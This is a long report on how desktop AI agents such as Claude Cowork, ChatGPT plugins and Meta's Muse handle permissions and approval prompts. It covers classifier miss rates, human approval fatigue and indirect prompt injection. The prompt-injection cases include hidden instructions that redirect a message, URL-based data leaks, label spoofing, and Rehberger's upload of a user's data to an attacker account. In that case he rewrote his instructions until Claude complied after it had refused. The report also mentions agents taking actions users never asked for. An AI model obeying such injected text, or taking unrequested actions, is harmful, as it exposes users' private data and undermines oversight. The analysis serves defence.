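The effect of a permission can change after the user has given it, as it did when Cowork moved to the cloud. Since 6 October 2026, new tasks that Pro and Max subscribers start on the desktop have run on Anthropic's servers. Earlier tasks that they started on their own computers continue to run locally. Anthropic says that when a cloud task opens a local file, the file is processed on its servers "rather than staying on your computer".

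The folder limit still applies, and a cloud task can reach the folder only while the desktop app is open. Even before the change, the text Claude read went to a model on a company's servers. But more of the work now happens off the user's machine, and Anthropic saves the sessions and finished files to the user's account.

Anthropic's guide to the change describes a setting that switches new tasks between cloud and local execution. Users with the new version of Claude, which combines chat and Cowork, do not have this setting. Someone who connected a folder because the work would stay on their own computer would need to reconsider that choice, although the folder permission looks the same.

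### What one broad permission covers

OpenAI's suggested prompts for its Messages plugin include finding birthdays in messages and adding them to the calendar. This task requires only the messages that mention birthdays and a way to add calendar entries. Full Disk Access gives access to far more data, including Time Machine backups, which may hold copies of documents the user has deleted.

This mismatch is partly due to macOS. Apple has not built an interface to Messages for ChatGPT, so the plugin uses existing macOS features. Up to macOS 27.2, no permission opens only the Messages database, so a maker that wants to read it directly has to ask for access to everything. The user then relies on the maker to use only what the task requires.

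Outsiders can't easily check whether that reliance is justified. Patrick Wardle, a macOS security expert, questioned Meta's assurances about Muse because of how much Full Disk Access allows, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скандал з iMessage*. Asked how Muse avoids reading other data once it has the permission, Meta repeated an earlier statement that reading messages is optional. None of this shows that Muse reads anything it shouldn't, but a later version of an agent could use the same permission for a new feature without macOS asking the user again.

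The permission also covers what other people have written. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Sataua that nobody who sends him messages would know if he had enabled the plugin, which he compares to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout finds that word "a little too strong", because spyware takes data without the user's permission and this feature is off by default, but he still sees a significant risk. End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, but it cannot stop the recipient from giving an AI company access to it.

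The Freedom of the Press Foundation sees this mainly as a question of trust between people, since a contact could always take a screenshot and store it on a company's servers. Walsh replies that a screenshot is one person breaking another's trust, whereas the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. Scale also matters, because setting up the plugin makes years of conversations searchable at once, while a screenshot captures a single exchange.

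Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude's computer use with "apps containing personal information of others". Taken literally, that advice would rule out almost every mail and messaging program.

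## Which actions need approval, and how is the prompt built?

The agent's maker, rather than macOS, provides the approval prompts, so the maker has to decide which actions need approval, how long an approval lasts, what the prompt shows and what the agent does if nobody answers.

### Actions that lead to a prompt

The simplest approach is to separate actions that read information from actions that change it. According to *Safety and approvals*, the French AI company Mistral divides connector functions into read-only ones, which get, list or search for information, and interactive ones, which create, update, delete, send or post it. Mistral recommends manual approval for interactive functions until the user trusts the connector.

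This puts adding a calendar entry in the same group as emptying a mailbox. OpenAI gives more weight to consequences, so an action in ChatGPT may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo.

Commands are especially hard to classify because a single command can delete files or send data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running any command or changing any file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some makers prohibit certain actions even if the user allows them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions among the things Claude may not do in Chrome.

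| Action | Why it is sensitive | How one product handles it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | Someone else receives the message | ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin asks before each message by default | MacRumors |
| Deleting | The user may not get the data back | Claude Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file | Anthropic |
| Sharing | Other people can see and copy the data | ChatGPT may ask before changing sharing settings | OpenAI |
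| Paying | The user may lose the money | Claude in Chrome may not make purchases | Anthropic |
| Running a command | One command can do any of the above | Claude Code asks before each command in manual mode | Anthropic |

Whether an action needs approval may depend on how the agent performs it. Cowork's deletion prompt, for example, does not cover computer use. Anthropic warns that Claude can delete files through computer use, including files outside the folders the user has connected.

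### How long an approval lasts

A ChatGPT approval card can offer several answers. "Allow once" covers only the current action. "Allow low-risk actions" approves the current action and lets ChatGPT take future low-risk actions through the same account without asking. "Always allow" covers all supported future actions. A user who only wants to send one email can therefore change the rule for later actions with the same click.

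OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" to members of organisation-managed workspaces, or for actions that require additional safety review. Anthropic lets administrators decide whether members may skip approval for connector tools that change data, according to its *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

In Chrome, a user can approve a single action or choose "Always allow actions on this site". Even with the second option, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation.

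With computer use, the user's approval of Mail covers both opening a message and clicking Send. Anthropic says it trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds or deleting files, but warns that Claude may occasionally do them anyway.

OpenAI warns that choosing "Always allow" for a conversation in the Apple Messages plugin removes the user's last chance to check the text, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT отримав доступ до приватних чатів на Mac*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

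The permission limits who receives a message, but not what it contains. One request MacRumors lists for the plugin is to check the calendar and reply to someone with free times for dinner. If the user has set that chat to always allow, a reply that also mentions a medical appointment would go out without review, and in a group chat everyone would see it.

### Approving a plan or each step

A user can also approve a plan before the work begins. Claude in Chrome has used both methods. In its older side panel, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will visit and the approach it will follow, and the user can approve it or ask for changes. Claude then works within the approved plan, but still asks before certain sensitive actions and before visiting a site not on the list.

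In the newer panel, which runs as a Cowork session, Claude in manual mode requests approval for each action, with no plan for the user to approve first. It may ask a question or two before the first request. The user can allow the action once, allow all actions on that website or refuse.

A plan shows how the steps fit together, so the user can spot a misunderstood task before anything happens. But the agent writes the plan before reading the material, so a plan for the invoice task could include "reply to the supplier" before the reply has been written. Some parts of a plan are easier to enforce than others. Software can check a web address against a list of approved sites, but judging whether an action still fits the agreed approach takes interpretation.

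### The invoice under three policies

Suppose the invoice task takes six actions: the agent searches the mail, opens the supplier's message, opens the attached invoice, reads the budget spreadsheet, saves a note and sends the reply. The number of approval prompts depends on the policy.

| Policy | Prompts for one invoice | Prompts for 20 invoices | What the user can check in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
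| Ask at every step | 6 | 120 | Each message and file the agent wants to open, the note and the reply |
| Ask only for sensitive actions | 1 | 20 | The reply and its recipient |
| Approve the plan once | 1 | 1, if one plan covers them all | The intended steps, but not the text of any reply |

These are minimum counts, since the second policy needs another prompt if the note would overwrite an existing one. Combining a plan with approval for sensitive actions takes two prompts for one invoice, and the second shows the finished reply.

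If the agent picks last month's invoice by mistake, a user who approves every step could notice when the agent asks to open the message. Under the second policy, the user sees only the reply and has to spot the error from its amount or date. Under the third, the agent could follow the approved plan and still send the wrong answer.

Asking for approval only before sensitive actions seems the best fit for a single invoice, since the prompt comes before the one step the user cannot undo. But if the user has given the agent standing permission to write to this supplier, no prompt appears and the user loses that protection.

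### What the prompt shows

For an email, the proposed action includes the recipient's address, the text and any attachments. The software can show these details as they are or summarize them.

The prompt in ChatGPT's Messages plugin covers the message's text and recipients. OpenAI is less specific about the general approval card for connected applications, which it says shows the application and the proposed action.

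The details shown in an approval prompt matter because an agent can take the type of action the user wanted but get the contents wrong. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session from the company's developer conference, gives the example of a user who wants to message their mother. A hidden instruction in something the model reads changes the recipient to the attacker. The user could notice the change if the prompt showed the full address, but not if it showed only "Send this message?"

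Deletion prompts have a similar problem. A question on Apple's developer forum suggests having Siri warn, "This will delete 42 entries." The number would alert a user who expected to delete three entries, but not one who expected to delete a different 42. A list of the entries would help more, though it would be tedious to listen to.

A summary written by the agent's own model can also mislead. Anthropic designed its automatic check for Claude Code to hide Claude's explanations and descriptions from the checking model, because they could lead that model to make a bad decision. A reassuring description could mislead a person in the same way, so an approval prompt should show the action itself, even when it adds an explanation. But few users outside programming could judge a long command.

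### When nobody answers

Agents increasingly work while the user is away, so a prompt may go unanswered for hours. For a Cowork tool set to "Always ask", Anthropic says Claude pauses until the user allows or declines the action. A scheduled task may wait or finish without the tool. In the second case, the user could return to a completed invoice task and find that the supplier never got a reply.

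The user can avoid this by choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs", which creates a standing permission for that task. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that send messages or make purchases, since the user cannot watch them as they run.

Claude Code can run in a mode that has no window for prompts. Because it can't ask the user for approval in this mode, the program stops if its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Neither Cowork nor Claude Code treats a lack of response as approval in these cases. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT sometimes denies a sensitive action without asking the user.

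### Who decides that an action is sensitive

A maker can set a fixed rule for which actions need approval, let the agent's model decide, or have a second model screen each action. Many products combine these methods.

**A fixed rule** produces the same decision every time. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode, even the one that skips approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Apple recommends such deterministic protections as a baseline because developers can audit them more easily.

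But a fixed rule based on the type of action can require approval for writing a harmless note and let through a harmful "read". Apple describes an attack in which a user asks for a summary of an email, and hidden instructions steer the model to open a web page whose address contains the email's text. Opening the page looks like reading, but it sends the email's text to the attacker.

Rules also rely on correct labels. In Cowork's Auto mode, a connector tool set to "Always allow" runs without an automated check unless the connector marks it as destructive. If the connector's developer forgot to mark a tool that deletes messages, it could delete them without that check.

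**The agent's own model** has the whole task in its context, so it can distinguish a routine reply from an unusual one. But a mistake about the task can also affect its decision to request approval. Anthropic reports a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a job on a shared computer system, and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name. A model that has confused two jobs may fail to check with the user because it has not detected the mistake. A hidden instruction that changes the agent's action can also stop it from requesting approval.

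**A second model** can check the action without sharing the first model's mistake. Meta's Sentinel has this role in Muse. In OpenAI Codex's Auto-review mode, a separate agent receives the planned action and recent context and can approve low-risk actions, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*. A second model can still misjudge what the user wanted or block work the user asked for.

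### How Anthropic's auto mode works

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this kind of screening. It introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode handles a proposed action in stages:

1. Fixed rules let some actions through, such as reading and searching files. Edits inside the user's project folder also go through, because programmers can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of their files.
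2. A classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, examines everything else. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage looks at the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the second stage blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it turns to the user.

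The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the files or web pages the agent has read. This makes it harder for instructions hidden in those files or pages to influence the decision, but it also means the classifier cannot always determine where a detail came from, such as the name of the job the agent wants to cancel.

Anthropic drops some of the user's standing permissions in auto mode. For example, a programmer may have allowed every command that starts with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, that rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

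### How often auto mode gets it wrong

Anthropic first tested the classifier on three sets of actions and later published further results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test with much worse results. All these figures come from coding work.

| Test material | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Source |
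|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | – | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | – | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – | Anthropic |
| 1,053 trials with a clearly dangerous command | 11% | – | Anthropic |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | – | Anthropic |
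| 253 actions from a stress test | 81% | 19.8% | BestHub |

The second row is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, because Claude attempted those actions in real sessions. But the sample is only 52 actions, so the 17% figure (about nine actions) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

On its own, the first stage of the two-stage design missed only 6.6% of these dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced the unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but let more of the dangerous actions through.

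In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. When one user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, the classifier treated the request as permission for a command that overwrites the code's shared history. An instruction such as "deal with this supplier" could cause the same error in mail, since it might mean drafting a reply, sending one or cancelling the contract.

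Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode over two weeks and shared its successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic says these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the figure is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

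The stress test varied how many objects an action would affect and how critical the system was. Some actions were outside the classifier's scope, but the miss rate among the 160 within it was still 70.3%. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model judged the actions with human verification. The result is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary sessions. But it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of task, so it is risky to apply a figure from coding to mail.

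On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it tested the mode with outside experts and strengthened it across its products, but that the published data are specifically about Claude Code. Mistakes can be harder to undo in mail than in coding, because a sent email can't reliably be recalled, whereas a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

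In the invoice task, Auto mode would probably send the reply without a prompt if the user had set the mail tool to "Needs approval", because the user asked for a reply. If the check in Cowork works like the one in Claude Code, it would not have the invoice as input, so it could not detect the wrong amount in the reply. Anthropic recommends that users watch closely or consider manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

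### Confirming actions taken by Siri

Apple's system for Siri combines fixed information about an action with a judgement about the situation. Developers offer their applications' actions, such as deleting a photo, to Siri as App Intents. They can base an intent on one of Apple's schemas, which are standard definitions of common actions. Each schema includes information about the action's risk, such as whether it deletes something, sends data out or changes shared content.

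When Siri's model chooses an intent, Apple says the following happens:

1. Before the intent runs, the system combines its risk information with the current state of the system.
2. If the system rates the risk as high, it asks the user to confirm.
3. If the user confirms, the intent runs. If the user declines, it never starts.

Apple uses the seemingly harmless act of setting a kitchen timer to show why the current state matters. A hidden instruction could make the model write an attacker's text in the timer's label. When the user later asks for a list of timers, that text enters the model's context again. Always asking for approval to set a timer would annoy people, and never asking would allow this attack, so the system decides case by case.

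In Apple's *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer says Siri "may automatically confirm" intents with side effects, such as deletions, so developers cannot be certain that it will ask the user for approval. Developers who want their own prompt can call the function documented in Apple's *requestConfirmation()* before any work that might be destructive or unsafe. If the user cancels, the function produces an error, which the developer can use to stop the action.

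Developers can also require the user to unlock the device before an intent runs, so someone who picks up a locked phone cannot delete photos through Siri. Apple sets a default for each schema, and developers can only make it stricter.

Apple's Foundation Models framework gives developers who build their own agents a checkpoint called onToolCall, which runs before every action the model proposes. In Apple's example, an agent that plans a tea party must get the user's confirmation before it orders tea. The developer writes the check once, and it applies to every order the model tries to place. But the developer still has to decide which actions require confirmation and what the prompt should show.

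Siri's automatic confirmations apply when Siri runs an intent. ChatGPT's Messages plugin does not work through Siri, so the messages it sends do not go through this risk check, and the user has to rely on OpenAI's prompt.

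## Do people read the prompts they approve?

An approval prompt stops a harmful action only if the user reads it, understands it and refuses. Well before desktop agents existed, researchers were studying whether phone users do this.

### Permission screens on Android phones

In 2012, Android phones listed an application's permissions before installing it, and users could either accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in person.

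In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an application. People may overstate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched participants install a coupon application without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 people in this part of the analysis, four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suggest warning fatigue as a possible cause, because users saw such warnings for about 90% of applications.

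People also understood permissions poorly. Only eight of 302 answered all three questions about them correctly. The scoring was strict, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option, but many people misjudged what a permission allowed. When asked about a permission to read text messages, 38.5% thought it also covered email.

The screen did help some people. A fifth of the participants observed in person could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

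Android's permission list appeared once and described what an application could do in general, so it resembles a request for Full Disk Access more than an approval prompt. An agent's prompt concerns one specific action, which should be easier to judge, but the user may see dozens a day.

### Two experiments with agents

The best evidence on agents comes from two experiments published in August 2026. In both, the researchers knew which requests users should refuse and recorded what users did.

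Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 adults in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40% of those that went beyond the tasks.

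| Action the tasks did not require | Participants who approved it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Approving the call to the airport may have been reasonable, since a traveller might welcome it. The refusal rate rises to 68% when that action is excluded. Even so, about a third of the group let the agent read private messages, even though this had nothing to do with the tasks.

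Another group of 35 people first set standing rules for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the requests that went too far. This figure is not fully comparable with the first group's because these participants saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask".

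Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions that they had said before the simulation the agent should never take. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, including those who had let the most through.

Anthropic ran a larger experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and the dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

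The sample is too large for chance to explain the low figure. But Anthropic published the figure to support making its automatic check the default, and the testers had less at stake than they would on their own projects. The drop over a session is consistent with fatigue, although testers who went through more prompts may also have differed from the rest.

The refusal rates of 60% and 14% probably differ because the tasks were different. More than a third of the requests in Yan's simulation went too far, so participants had good reason to check each one. The prompts also stated the recipient, the amount or the data involved in plain language. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many harmless ones while concentrating on other work. An agent's request to send an email may be as readable as Yan's prompts, but in ordinary use harmful requests are likely to be at least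 as rare as in Anthropic's test.

Careful reading may not be enough either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that did not show. It reports that participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. The study tested finished work, not approval prompts, but an email awaiting approval can contain the same kind of error, such as a reply to a supplier that quotes last month's amount.

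### What a high approval rate can show

In real use, people approve almost every prompt. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone does not prove that people approve prompts without reading them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who reads every prompt and judges it perfectly will approve 99.9% of them, while someone who never reads will approve 100%. A rate of 97% is compatible with careful reading because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably fine. The share of harmful requests that users refuse would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

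Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people do engage with plans. But a user may reject a plan just to get a better one, without having spotted any danger.

A change in the rate over time is just as ambiguous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that users may disagree with an agent less often because they have become more compliant, not because the agent has improved. It recommends planting known errors to see whether people catch them, as Anthropic did in its experiment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes the same test, and also measuring how long people take to approve an agent's suggestions and how often they edit them.

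Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off approval prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. These users may be avoiding prompts because they are tired of them, or because they are working somewhere the agent can do little damage.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not assigned to the modes at random, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work.

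<br>

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. People tend to report things that went wrong, so these numbers cannot show how often review works.

### What users say about themselves

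Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| Statement | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
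| I check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more closely | 76.6% |

These answers are weaker evidence than the experiments because people may not know, or may not admit, how little they read. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and online communities, and their respondents know far more about software than most people who use a mail agent. Still, the last answer suggests that attention is selective, and that a user who approves a file search without reading the prompt may pause before approving a deletion.

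One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Alpert, a software developer, admits she usually approves when an agent asks about a specific command. These remarks help explain the behaviour but cannot show how common it is.

### The dispute over "trust this folder"

When they start, coding agents often ask the broader question of whether the user trusts the project folder. In October 2026, two companies and a security researcher disagreed about how much a user's "yes" should count.

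The security company Forever Security found that a file in a malicious project could read other files on the computer through the browser built into some coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports and cited the prompt that asks users to trust a project, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that people can't use a project in these tools without trusting it, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'" and the prompt "provides zero protection to the user".

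Weizman gives no figures for how many people accept. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) notes that his company, Forever Security, sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes its report partly advertising, though the article describes the technical details as well documented. "Everyone" and "zero" are surely exaggerations, but his point about usability does not depend on them. If refusing means giving up the tool, a user who accepts has not necessarily judged the folder to be safe.

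The prompt's wording may make it even easier to accept. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks whether the project is "one you trust", with "Yes, I trust this folder" as the default. An earlier version warned that the project could run code. It also let the user trust the folder while keeping its helper programs off, but Anthropic removed that option.

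The makers' position has some logic, because developers normally run the code of a project they trust, and that code could often read the same files without any flaw in the browser. In July 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument about a different flaw, which meant an approval prompt could show the name of a harmless file while the edit changed another one. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this "outside our threat model", since the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Claude Code now warns users in such cases.

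This argument settles who made the decision, but not whether the person understood it. Someone who trusts a folder so an agent can work in it has not clearly agreed to give a file there access to the rest of the disk. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own finding, a month later, that testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

Anthropic's response to these reports was not entirely consistent either. It rejected the report Forever Security filed on 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. If both described the same flaw, the trust prompt was not enough reason to dismiss it.

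### When fewer prompts protect better

If people pay less attention as prompts multiply, asking less often could stop more harm. The following calculation is an illustration with invented inputs.

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day, or 14,600 a year, and one in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 14.6 harmful actions a year. Under one policy, the agent asks about every action, and the tired user refuses 20% of the harmful ones. Under the other, it asks about only five actions a day. These include 80% of the harmful ones, and the more attentive user refuses 60% of those.

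| | Ask about everything | Ask about five actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a year | 14,600 | 1,825 |
| Harmful actions the user is asked about | 14.6 | 11.7 |
| Harmful actions the user refuses | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 11.7 | 7.6 |

The second policy stops more than twice as much harm with an eighth of the prompts. Of the 7.6 harmful actions that still go ahead, 2.9 never trigger a prompt.

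More generally, let *c* be the share of harmful actions that the selective policy asks about. Let *r*(few) and *r*(all) be the shares of harmful requests that the user refuses under the two policies. Asking less often protects better when

*c* × *r*(few) > *r*(all)

With *c* at 80% and *r*(all) at 20%, the selective policy is better if the user refuses more than 25% of the harmful requests it shows them. If the user refuses 60%, the policy is better as long as it asks about more than a third of the harmful actions. The total number of harmful actions affects how much harm each policy stops but not which one is better, as long as the refusal rates stay the same.

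The two experiments suggest different answers to whether showing users fewer prompts helps. If Anthropic's 5% stands for a user who sees every request and its 17% for one who sees few, the selective policy stops more harmful actions, but still only about 2.0 of the 14.6, compared with 0.7 when the user sees every request. In Yan's study, a third group of 44 people received ten prompts instead of 18, including all seven requests that went too far. They refused 54% of those seven, slightly less than the 60% in the group that saw every request. Showing fewer prompts therefore didn't help, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

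*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation and reaches a result similar to the illustration's. In one version, the reviewer is fully reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. Asking about every action lets 57% of the dangerous actions through, and asking about only 64% of actions lowers that to 42%. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people, so the simulation shows what such fatigue would lead to but is not evidence of how strong fatigue is.

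Developers can reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, close to the reduction in the illustration. People may also welcome better-timed prompts. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and they finished 13.5% faster. These figures don't measure how much harm users prevent.

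For desktop agents in mail and files, nobody has published measurements of the inputs that matter most: how often an agent proposes a harmful action in ordinary use, how the refusal rate changes with the number of prompts when people handle their own mail for weeks, and what share of harmful actions a selective policy would catch. The last is hard to measure when people disagree about what is harmful. The calculation also counts every harmful action equally, although a misfiled note matters far less than a medical letter sent to the wrong person.

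## Can an email or a document take over the agent?

With indirect prompt injection, an attacker can use an email, a document or a web page to make an agent give them access to a user's files. Researchers have made this work against products from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Nearly all the public evidence comes from proofs of concept without real victims, so it does not show how often such attacks happen to ordinary users.

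### Why a model obeys text in an email

The model processes everything in its context, including the user's request and the supplier's message, as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models cannot reliably judge how important an instruction is by where it came from. If a web page contains an instruction to find private data and email it to someone, he says there is "a very good chance" that the model will follow it.

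Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A badly written website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. They are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and emails are written in ordinary language too.

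Agent software labels the parts of the context, for example to mark where the user's request and a tool's result begin. Makers also train their models to resist instructions from outside sources. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Meta trained Muse's model for "inherent awareness of prompt injection". Training makes the model less likely to obey a stranger's text, but does not guarantee that it will refuse. Whether an attack works still depends on its wording, and the same text may fail once and work the next time.

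An attacker can also imitate the labels. Meta disclosed one such attack on Muse on 2 November 2026, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. A malicious web page copied the style of messages from Muse's own browsing tool, which led the agent to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta paid $90,000 to the researcher who found the flaw.

In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and may have done nothing unusual. People sometimes confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

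### Three conditions for theft

A hidden instruction helps an attacker only if the agent has something worth stealing and a way to send it out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The invoice task involves all three.

| Condition | What meets it in the invoice task | What the user loses by removing it |
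|---|---|---|
| Private data | The mailbox and the budget spreadsheet | The agent cannot find the invoice or compare the amounts |
| Untrusted content | The supplier's message and attachment, and any other email the agent opens | The agent can work only with material the user wrote or checked |
| A way to send data out | The reply, and any web page the agent can open | The user has to send the reply, and the agent cannot look anything up online |

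A single connector can meet all three conditions. If it can both read and send mail, anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the agent, and the agent can mail the results back. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, that could read public comments from strangers, open private projects and publish text.

The third condition is hard to rule out because forbidding the agent to send mail blocks only the most obvious way for data to leave. The agent can also leak an email by opening a web page whose address contains the stolen text, as in the attack Apple describes, by loading an image, or by giving the user a link to click.

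Willison lists 14 such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Claude's iPhone app. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. But the model is still as likely to follow hidden instructions as before, so attackers can steal data again if they find another open route.

An agent with no way to send anything could still follow a hidden instruction to delete files or put a false figure in a note. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three conditions. This is difficult with a desktop agent, since a mail assistant that never reads mail from strangers would be of little use. He says some design methods help developers, but not users who combine tools themselves.

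### The file theft in Claude Cowork

The best-documented case involving a desktop agent began before the agent existed. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude's code-running feature access to the internet. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* says this access was on by default on certain plans. The default settings let Claude reach only a short list of approved addresses, mainly so it could install software packages.

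Security researcher Johann Rehberger found a gap in that list, which he describes in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The first entry was the address programs use to reach Anthropic's own services, which include file storage and are open to anyone with a suitable Anthropic account. Claude could therefore upload a user's data through an approved address into somebody else's account.

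In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a document. Instructions in the document made Claude retrieve the user's most recent conversation, save it as a file and upload it to the attacker's account. The method could upload up to 30 megabytes per file. It worked on the first try, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because parts of the instructions looked suspicious. Rehberger rewrote them until Claude complied again.

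Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned the safety of the model. Rehberger disagreed, writing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed a mistake in its process.

His objection matters because, if the fault lies in the model, the remedy is more training, which can only make attacks less likely. Rehberger proposed changing the sandbox so that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That restriction would hold even if an attack fooled the model, though he thought other addresses on the list might allow similar attacks.

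#### From the chat to the desktop

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026. Two days later, and 81 days after Rehberger's report, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same route was open there. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes what the user in the demonstration did:

1. The user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploaded a Word file that looked like a skill for analysing such documents. It also contained instructions in white text too small to see.
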